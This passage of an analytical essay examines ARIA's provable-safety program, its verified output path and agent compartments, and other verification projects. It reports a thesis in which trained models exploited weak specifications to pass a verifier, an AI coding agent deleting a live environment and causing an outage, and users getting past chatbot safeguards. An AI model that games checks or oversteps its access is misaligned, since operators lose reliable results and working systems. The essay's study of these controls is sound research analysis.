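Customers work much more slowly than this. The Pentagon can take 12 to 18 months just to test an upgrade to an older weapon, and a power company is unlikely to be much quicker with anything that might cause an outage. A blue team could therefore receive seven or eight reports from attackers before any operator decides whether to install its work. Teams will probably improve faster at surviving the red team than at producing something an operator can maintain.

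We can use the budget to gauge how much ARIA expects from AI. A blue team typically has two to four people, and four people working for six weeks provide about 0.46 person-years of labor. At the rate researchers achieved on seL4, roughly 340 lines per person-year, they would verify about 160 lines per cycle. To verify all 9,300 lines of seL4 in one cycle, they would have to work nearly 60 times as fast. Lines of code vary a lot in how hard they are to verify, but a team that reported its size, labor and computing costs would be testing ARIA's hypothesis. Surviving a red team doesn't test it, because small pieces of verified software have done that before.

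By October 2026 ARIA was funding eight cybersecurity projects, more than it had planned. It said only that they ranged from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices, and gave no results. In November ARIA still said that it would announce the successful teams in the coming months. A team that started on September 1 would have finished its first cycle in late October, so some attack reports may exist. The call also stayed open for more blue teams. Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* lists a further deadline of October 31 and awards of £2.5 million to £3.5 million.

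### Discipline or retreat?

Kathleen Fisher, who started DARPA's verified-helicopter program, now runs ARIA, and both the new thesis and the new call cite that program as proof that the approach can work. Her appointment may have made cybersecurity more attractive, but the public record doesn't show that it was the deciding factor. Dalrymple proposed the firewall while Fisher was still ARIA's incoming chief executive, and her predecessor approved the first cancellation.

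A better argument is that the new domain restores discipline, because attackers and existing standards both put pressure on researchers. ARIA doesn't control what attackers will find. One of its suggested targets is SSH, the protocol that administrators use to log in to servers. A drop-in replacement has to follow the published standard and work with existing programs, including when several events happen at once. Researchers can't simplify those requirements away, just as the helicopter team couldn't simplify Boeing's mission computer. However, ARIA treats a full replacement as the stretch goal. The minimum version covers only reading messages, the encrypted connection and the login, so a team can still stop where the work gets difficult.

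The argument that ARIA retreated starts from its 2024 statement that verified software suits a simplified version of its method. Writing a trustworthy world model was the most original and uncertain part of the program, and for much network software a team hardly needs one. Work on harder systems continues, and ARIA's *Funded projects* lists at least 11 active theory projects in September 2026, on subjects such as certifying AI agents and verifying machine learning. But once the pilots and any extensions end, no team has to make that theory work for a particular grid or drug supplier. ARIA has said only that it might hold another applications call in 2027, the year the program ends.

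ARIA also defines the domain narrowly, concentrating on what it calls "pure cyber", which excludes misconfigured systems, deceived employees, compromised suppliers and physical side channels. Configuration errors had helped DARPA's attackers take over the original helicopter. By the estimate ARIA uses, pure cyber accounts for 30 to 40% of the cost of cyberattacks, so even perfect verification would not prevent most of the damage. ARIA acknowledges the excluded routes and argues that closing one route of attack lets defenders concentrate on the rest, which is reasonable as long as nobody describes the result as unhackable.

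ARIA's old objection that people already believed in verified software also matters. One of the three kinds of impact ARIA still wants from the program is "discursive impact", meaning evidence that changes what people in AI safety, engineering, governance and standards think is achievable. If the AI community accepted in 2024 that verified software was possible, one more verified component should change few minds.

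Nora Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple as director, replies in SoTA Letters' *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* that formal methods have never become standard in industry, and that people now doubt AI can change this across the software society relies on. The reply is fair, but it means the results should be judged by whether they resolve that doubt. A large component that a few people verified in weeks, and that an operator then kept up to date, would resolve it, but a small verified gateway would not, however well it survived an attack. Ammann also concedes that getting specifications right for real systems remains hard.

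ARIA changed its view of which danger was most urgent and chose a field where known methods could help quickly, so neither "discipline" nor "retreat" describes the change very well. Given that view, the new targets are probably better than the old ones. But by ARIA's account customers played no part in the decision, so the change is poor evidence that customers improve the choice of problem. It is better evidence that a funder can impose some discipline by itself, through red teams, publication rules and conditions on adoption. ARIA has not yet published the results that would show whether this works as well as a demanding customer.

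The 2024 criteria required a baseline so that an operator could see whether the new system beat the old one. ARIA's 2026 criteria for success include performance under attack but no longer require a comparison with the ordinary software that the verified component would replace. A red team's failure to break into the verified component would show very little if the team would also have failed to break into the ordinary software.

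### What verified network software shows about a model

A verified firewall or login server provides almost no evidence about how a language model behaves, because the proof would be the same if language models did not exist. It may still protect a hospital from an attacker who uses a model, which is a real contribution to AI safety in a broad sense.

Some of ARIA's other targets are much closer to frontier AI, and the 2026 program improves on its predecessor in this respect. The inference stack is one of the ARIA call's four areas of particular interest. Two of the suggested projects treat the model as a possible attacker.

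In the first, a team would verify the path by which a model's outputs leave the system. Every message and every attempt to use a tool would have to pass through a fixed series of checks. ARIA describes this guarantee as structural, meaning that the proof covers whether each output goes through the checks but not whether the checks give the right answer.

A little arithmetic shows what such a proof is worth. Let *b* be the fraction of harmful outputs that get around the checks, and *m* the fraction of the remaining ones that the checks wrongly approve. The fraction that escapes is

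*b* + (1 − *b*)*m*.

The proof makes *b* zero. With made-up values of *b* = 0.10 and *m* = 0.02, it reduces the escaping fraction from 11.8% to 2%. If the checks are poor, with *m* = 0.50, the fraction falls only from 55% to 50%. The proof matters more against a deliberate attacker, who would use a known bypass every time, pushing *b* toward 1. But the escaping fraction after the proof is still *m*, and reducing *m* means recognizing harmful content, for which nobody has a complete specification.

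The second project concerns AI agents, models that use software tools to carry out tasks. Each agent would run in its own compartment and hold unforgeable tokens for the files, tools and network connections it may use. A verified program would block access to anything else. The stated goal is to limit a compromised agent to the powers it already has, not to make the agent benign.

This is a strong guarantee when an agent needs few powers. An agent that sorts photographs can work without network access, and a proof can then rule out that it sends them over the network. An office assistant needs to read documents and send email, and those two permissions are enough to leak the documents. A narrower rule could let the assistant email only colleagues, but the assistant might still send one colleague another's medical records. The rules that would prevent this depend on what the documents contain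 and who should see them, so a proof about permissions rules out less as the agent becomes more useful.

A demanding customer could be valuable here. A hospital could list which permissions its assistant needs, and an AI company could say how much delay from extra checks its service can tolerate. In describing its stakeholder group, ARIA mentions infrastructure operators and cybersecurity specialists, but not the AI developers and cloud companies that would have to install a verified output path in their own systems.

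## Other provable-safety projects: who pays, who uses the result and what was demonstrated

The two founding proposals of provable AI safety didn't name an AI developer or a cloud company as a customer either, and the projects that followed have mostly worked on ordinary software.

### The founding proposals

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, argue that proof is the only way to be certain of controlling artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can do. They want hardware that runs only programs that come with a proof of their own safety. Since nobody can yet formalize "don't drive humanity extinct", they suggest starting with four easier fields: cybersecurity, blockchains, privacy and critical infrastructure. They don't mention any operator in these fields that had agreed to use the results.

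Their argument that proof is necessary relies on computers having a finite number of states. If a safety property holds in every case, a proof of it exists. So if there is no proof, the property can be violated, and a powerful AGI may find out how. This argument is valid for a precise property of a precisely described machine. But a proof can exist without anyone having found it, and the shortest one may be far too long to write down, so a system without a known proof may still be safe.

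Tegmark and Omohundro expect that powerful, provably safe AI systems will generally not be neural networks. A network would learn a skill, and then AI would extract the learned algorithm and rewrite it as ordinary code with a proof. This explains why people worried about AGI might work on verifying conventional programs. Better tools for verifying ordinary code will eventually help verify AI behavior too if the extraction works, but otherwise they will help only with the software around a model.

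*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) sets out the combination of world model, specification and verifier that ARIA's gatekeeper used. It gives eight example applications but names no user for any of them: translating code between programming languages, self-driving cars, household robots, medical diagnosis, managing data centers, replacing buggy software, screening DNA orders and stabilizing the climate.

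The examples vary greatly in difficulty. Translated code has to behave like the original, which is a fairly clear specification. It is less clear how to specify that a household robot should clean rooms and bring people things while "ensuring no harm comes to humans". The data-center example, which is the closest to frontier AI, would keep different customers' programs apart and stop unauthorized programs from using the processors. A cloud company would be the obvious customer.

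Some of the authors later chose demonstrations themselves. Dalrymple and Ammann did so for ARIA, and Tegmark did so with the Beneficial AI Foundation, an American charity that works on verified software.

### Five projects compared

The foundation has two main projects, a benchmark for AI-written verified programs and an effort to verify code used by the messaging app Signal. Three projects at other organizations are useful comparisons. *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers* (Klaus, Tolmach and Conejero, 2026) describes work for the Ethereum Foundation, which supports the Ethereum blockchain. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, verified Cedar, a language for writing rules about who may access what. Microsoft's *Verifying Rust cryptography in SymCrypt, from standards to code* covers the company's own cryptographic library.

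| Project | Who pays or employs the team | Intended user | Domain | What the team showed | Bearing on frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vericoding benchmark | Beneficial AI Foundation and MIT | Researchers who build AI provers | Mostly single functions | AI can write many small verified programs | Indirect, through cheaper proofs |
| Signal's code | Beneficial AI Foundation | Signal and other users of the same libraries | Cryptography and messaging | Proofs about arithmetic functions, with the larger task under way | Could protect connections to an AI service |
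| Ethereum's zkEVM project | Ethereum Foundation | Ethereum | Cryptography | AI-written proofs about production code | Mostly through reusable tools |
| Cedar | Amazon | AWS, Cloudflare, MongoDB and others | Access rules | Proofs about a model of the software, which Amazon tests against the real code | Could limit what an AI agent may do |
| SymCrypt | Microsoft | Microsoft and users of its products | Cryptography | Verified code for two standard algorithms | Could protect data and model weights |

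None of the five teams proved anything about how a language model behaves. The projects with an obvious user are also the least related to language model behavior.

### The vericoding benchmark

One of the challenges Tegmark and Omohundro listed at the end of their paper was to build a large database of verified programs. *A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) is a step toward that, with 12,504 specifications, of which 10,868 passed the team's checks for format and quality. "Vericoding" means having an AI write both a program and its proof from a formal specification. One task is to write a program that adds two binary numbers. The specification requires the output to contain only zeros and ones, and its value to equal the sum of the inputs.

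The success rates that ARIA cites count a task as solved if any of nine models solved it. Each model usually had five attempts, with the error messages returned after each failure, so a task could get 45 attempts in total. The best single model did considerably worse:

| Language | Solved by at least one model | Best single model |
|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 82.2% | 67.5% (Claude Opus 4.1) |
| Verus, for programs in Rust | 44.3% | 30.9% (GPT-5) |
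| Lean | 26.8% | 17.9% (GPT-5) |

Tasks involving very large numbers, which are the most similar to cryptography, were harder than average. At least one model solved 48% of them in Dafny, 13% in Lean and 5% in Verus.

Bursuc and colleagues also inspected a small random sample of the successes by hand. About 9% had specifications that were too weak, and another 15% had specifications that AI had translated poorly from another language. A proof that code meets such a specification is still valid, but the task may be easier than the benchmark's designers intended.

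These scores are for 2025 models, and newer models would probably do much better. On an older Dafny test, where the AI is given the program and only has to add hints for the proof, the best score rose from 68% to 89% in a little over a year. The small size of the benchmark's tasks is a more lasting limitation. Most require one function, and solutions typically take fewer than 100 lines, so even a perfect score would be little evidence that AI could verify an inference stack.

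In *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, an MIT thesis that Tegmark supervised, Tan (2026) trained open-source models by rewarding them whenever the Dafny verifier accepted a program. The success rate rose from 2.2% to 58.1%, but the models had learned to exploit gaps in the specifications instead of writing the intended programs. The incomplete specification for linear search had the same weakness.

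Tan measured a rise from 9.7% to 31.1% after removing the vulnerable tasks and letting the model revise its answers. The 58% and 31.1% results come from different sets of tasks, so the gap between them doesn't measure the amount of cheating, but the 31.1% result is more believable.

Tan built a system that split Lean proofs into smaller steps and repaired failed attempts. With the same model, this raised the success rate on a pilot set from 46.2% to 69.2%. The system also solved 7 of 42 previously unsolved tasks in another benchmark.

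### Code that people already use

The foundation's second project began with a Rust library called curve25519-dalek. Beneficial AI Foundation gives its use by Signal, by the anonymity network Tor and by other security software as a reason for verifying it. The library works with remainders after division by *p* = 2²⁵⁵ − 19. Such numbers don't fit into a computer's usual 64-bit words, so the library stores each one in five words, *a*₀ to *a*₄, which together represent

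*a*₀ + 2⁵¹*a*₁ + 2¹⁰²*a*₂ + 2¹⁵³*a*₃ + 2²⁰⁴*a*₄.

*Open tools and standards for scaling software verification* (Tegmark, 2026) gives the specification of one function that works on this form. For any input, the output must have the same remainder as the input, and both the whole number and each of its five words must stay below a limit. Without these limits, a word can grow large enough to overflow in a later calculation and give a wrong answer.

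The library's code is a better test than the benchmark in one respect, because its developers wrote it to be fast, not easy to verify. A proof about the arithmetic shows that the code computes what the designers intended, but not that the encryption is hard to break.

*Software Verification in Lean* (Bhargavan, 2026) reports that in April 2026 the foundation, together with the organization that develops Lean, announced a much larger effort called Signal Shot. The first stage has two parallel parts. One proves security properties of Signal's protocols, using abstract models of an attacker, and the other proves that individual functions in the code are correct. A second stage is meant to connect the two. Until that is done, the proofs will not show that the app follows the protocol.

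Signal uses the code, but that doesn't make it a demanding customer for the proof. Tegmark's list of collaborators includes people from Microsoft, Google, the security company Galois and several universities, but nobody identified as working for Signal. Runtime Verification, which has an interest in the project because it plans to take part, says in its blog post *From Rust Source Code to Mathematical Proof* that the foundation is funding the work.

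Signal's developers played a larger role in earlier work with Cryspen, a company that makes verified cryptography. Cryspen's *Helping Secure Signal's Post-Quantum Transition* (2025) describes Signal's work to add protection against future quantum computers. Signal's design needed to use a standard algorithm in increments, which cryptographic libraries don't normally allow. Cryspen added this feature to its library at the developers' request, then helped verify Signal's new code. The request is good evidence that the customer imposed a constraint the researchers had not chosen.

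The Ethereum project also had a user with a lot to lose. It concerns software that lets one computer prove to others that it ran a program correctly, without them rerunning it. Runtime Verification warns that a bug in one step could silently invalidate every proof the software produces. Klaus and colleagues translated production code into Lean and used two companies' AI provers, with Lean checking every proof.

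The Signal, Ethereum and SymCrypt teams all use Aeneas, a program that translates Rust into Lean. The tool has carried over between three organizations, although all three applied it to cryptographic code in Rust. Tan reports that Aeneas cannot reliably handle some features of Rust, so the team working on Signal's library left out or rewrote the code that used them before translating it.

AI still did much worse on this code than on the benchmark. Tan turned the library's proofs into 190 tasks, with 5,123 statements to prove, and describes the first results as weak.

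### What Amazon's customers get

Amazon verifies software that it runs and sells, so its teams have users from the start. Its engineers proved properties of a Lean model of Cedar, and they test the Rust production version extensively against that model. Testing could miss a case where the two differ, and the proof would then not apply to the software that customers run. A research group might have verified only the model, but Amazon also needed fast production code that other companies could adopt.

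A proof that Cedar applies its rules correctly doesn't stop an agent from misusing a permission it has, and ARIA's compartments for AI agents have the same limit. Tan recounts that in late 2025 Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent, used its access to a live AWS system to delete and recreate the environment as a fix for a routine problem, which caused a 13-hour outage in one service.

Amazon also sells Automated Reasoning checks, which test a language model's answers against a customer's written policy. The system first turns the policy into logical rules. It then translates each answer into the same logic and checks whether the answer is consistent with the rules.

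Suppose an airline gives refunds only for tickets canceled within 24 hours, and a passenger canceled after 30 hours. If the chatbot promises a refund, the system records *hours* = 30 and *refund* = true, and finds that they contradict the rule. But if the passenger wrote "the next day" and the system translated that as *hours* = 24, the wrong answer would pass. The logical check is exact, but it depends on an AI to translate ordinary language, and that AI can make mistakes.

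The checks therefore don't guarantee that an answer is true. They cover only statements that the policy addresses, and if the policy is wrong, they will approve answers that repeat its errors. An answer that is consistent with the refund policy can still leak another passenger's details.

Even so, this product comes closer to checking a model's behavior than anything in the table. It works with a model of any size because it examines the answer rather than the weights. The customer supplies the specification, and a company that has to pay mistaken refunds has a good reason to make that specification correct. The approach suits refunds, leave policies and insurance claims, where written rules already exist.

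### The argument that this will not reach frontier AI

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a popular tool for testing software, thinks that formal verification belongs in a mix of approaches but that its supporters in AI safety claim too much for it. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds says even a model with a few billion parameters is far too large for verification tools. Treating its rounded numbers as exact would simplify the problem but make the conclusions irrelevant.

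Tegmark and Omohundro partly agree. They describe the inner workings of language models as too messy to verify easily, so they want to replace the models with code. The dispute is mainly about whether that replacement, or a gatekeeper with a world model, can avoid the problem.

Hatfield-Dodds doubts that explicit software can match machine learning at the tasks machine learning does best. Tegmark and Omohundro reply that neural networks are powerful because they can learn, and have no special advantage once trained. An extracted program might even run faster. This may be true of some skills, but more than three years after they wrote, the most capable models are still neural networks. Tegmark and Omohundro also concede that an AI may need to be at least as capable as an AGI before it can turn all its knowledge into code, which could be too late. Their alternative is to have a second AI study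 the first one's network.

The objection to world models is that somebody still has to show that the model matches reality. Both founding proposals use the example of a DNA synthesis machine that makes only sequences it can show to be safe. Hatfield-Dodds replies that biologists don't know what all the DNA in the human body does, let alone what every possible sequence would do to a person.

Dalrymple and colleagues suggest several ways to handle errors in the world model. The model can be deliberately pessimistic, so that its errors lead to refusals rather than accidents. The system can monitor for signs that the model is wrong and, if it finds any, shut down or switch to a backup. Operators can also approve an AI system for a limited period and then verify it again.

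These answers work better for some applications than for others. A power-grid controller may detect an unexpected voltage in time to switch to a backup. A DNA company would learn of a mistake only after shipping the order, so it would have to rely on a sufficiently pessimistic model, which might reject most useful research. The company could instead prove that its machine will not make any sequence on a list of known dangers. That is feasible and worthwhile, but it wouldn't protect against a pathogen that isn't on the list.

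Another objection is that someone using a chatbot over the internet can't tell whether the system that answers is the one described in the proof. Tegmark and Omohundro propose secure hardware that checks proofs and cryptographic signatures before it runs anything. This would help, but it requires trusting the hardware, and they list reliably detecting tampering among their unsolved challenges.

Supporters also argue that testing alone isn't enough. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that users got around ChatGPT's safeguards within a day of its release, despite months of evaluation. They also compare AI to bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, but better theory later cut the failure rate to under 0.4% per decade. This comparison supports careful modeling more than proof. Bridge engineers work with estimates and safety margins, and they don't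 face opponents searching for a load that will make the bridge collapse.

Dalrymple and colleagues say that verified cybersecurity, geofences and remote kill switches would be useful even if the most ambitious proposals fail. Hatfield-Dodds also favors verified tools but denies that they can replace other work on AI safety, partly because a user can easily turn a tool into an agent by repeatedly asking it what to do next and following its answers.

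The critics have the better case on model behavior, because nobody has demonstrated the extraction step or a trustworthy general world model at anything close to frontier scale. Verified code in an inference stack needs neither, so their arguments are much weaker there.

### AI developers as customers

Microsoft is the clearest case of an AI developer verifying its own code. It is releasing verified versions of two standard cryptographic algorithms, one designed to resist attacks by quantum computers, and AI agents write some of the proofs. Cryptography of this kind protects cloud services in general, so AI services can benefit, but that doesn't show that Microsoft wanted the proofs because of AI. The project also doesn't address isolation between AI customers or control over what a model can send out.

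Other signs are weaker. The Signal Shot collaborators include a Google employee who works on the Chrome browser, but that isn't a commitment by Google. Anthropic's proofs about 123 open-source libraries show that it can produce verification at scale, which makes it a supplier but not necessarily a customer. It would be stronger evidence if a developer specified a property of its own inference stack, paid for the proof and kept the proof up to date as the software changed.

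AI developers may be more eager to buy training problems, as Dalrymple expected. Tan's experiment suggests that selling to them could help keep specifications strong. A developer that trains a model on weak specifications gets a model that is good at exploiting them, so it has a direct interest in rejecting bad ones. A benchmark designer without such a buyer finds weak specifications mainly through manual checks. But developers would want precise and difficult problems, and a sorting program might meet that need just as well as a component that protects model weights.

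### Whether researchers choose demonstrations to impress funders

Some of the pressure from funders is documented. ARIA openly intended its first applications call to change people's minds. Its cybersecurity call sets conditions on deployment, and ARIA also rules out "pure tooling projects" whose main output isn't a complete security component. A benchmark wouldn't qualify on its own, and neither would a set of tools like the one that Atlas Computing, a non-profit, proposed in 2025 to help people write specifications, code and proofs with AI. A team that wants this money has to build something it can show, but the rule also pushes the team toward something an operator could use.

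ARIA cites both the benchmark and the Atlas paper to support its claim that AI is making verification cheaper. The benchmark has evidently been useful for making a case to funders or within funding organisations, but that doesn't show that Bursuc and colleagues designed it for that purpose. The reason they give is that existing benchmarks for verified programming were about a hundred times smaller than those for mathematical proof or ordinary coding. However, ARIA's summary gives the flattering 82% figure without mentioning that it combines the successes of nine models.

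The foundation's finances also don't fit the accusation well. Grantable, which summarizes American tax filings, lists assets of $721,000 for 2024 and two grants made by the foundation, totaling $360,000. The foundation needs money too, but its work on Signal's code doesn't depend on winning an ARIA competition. It may still want to impress donors or potential partners.

Convenience explains more of the choices. Bursuc and colleagues took their tasks from existing benchmarks and software documentation. Signal Shot's plan for its first stage refers to "shovel-ready functions", and the team working on Signal's library avoided code that Aeneas couldn't translate. These are sensible ways to begin, and fully funded researchers would have the same reasons to choose such targets. Whether funding or convenience drives the choice, the targets end up far from a language model's behavior. But replacing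 the funder wouldn't help much if the obstacle is that the tools can't handle anything closer.

Philanthropic money also supports work beyond conventional software. The US National Science Foundation's Safe Learning-Enabled Systems program, which began in 2023 with support from the group then called Open Philanthropy, funds academic research on systems with learned components. Most of the projects in the table don't address those components.

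The evidence is better for a milder criticism, that the same few people propose the approach, choose the tests and report the results. Tegmark co-wrote both founding proposals and the benchmark paper, supervised Tan's thesis and presents the foundation's work on Signal. The group has been open about failures, including the specification hacking and the weak results on cryptographic code. But an outsider who had to run the software would be more likely to object to the choice of target. Signal's developers did so in effect when they asked Cryspen for a feature that the usual libraries lacked.
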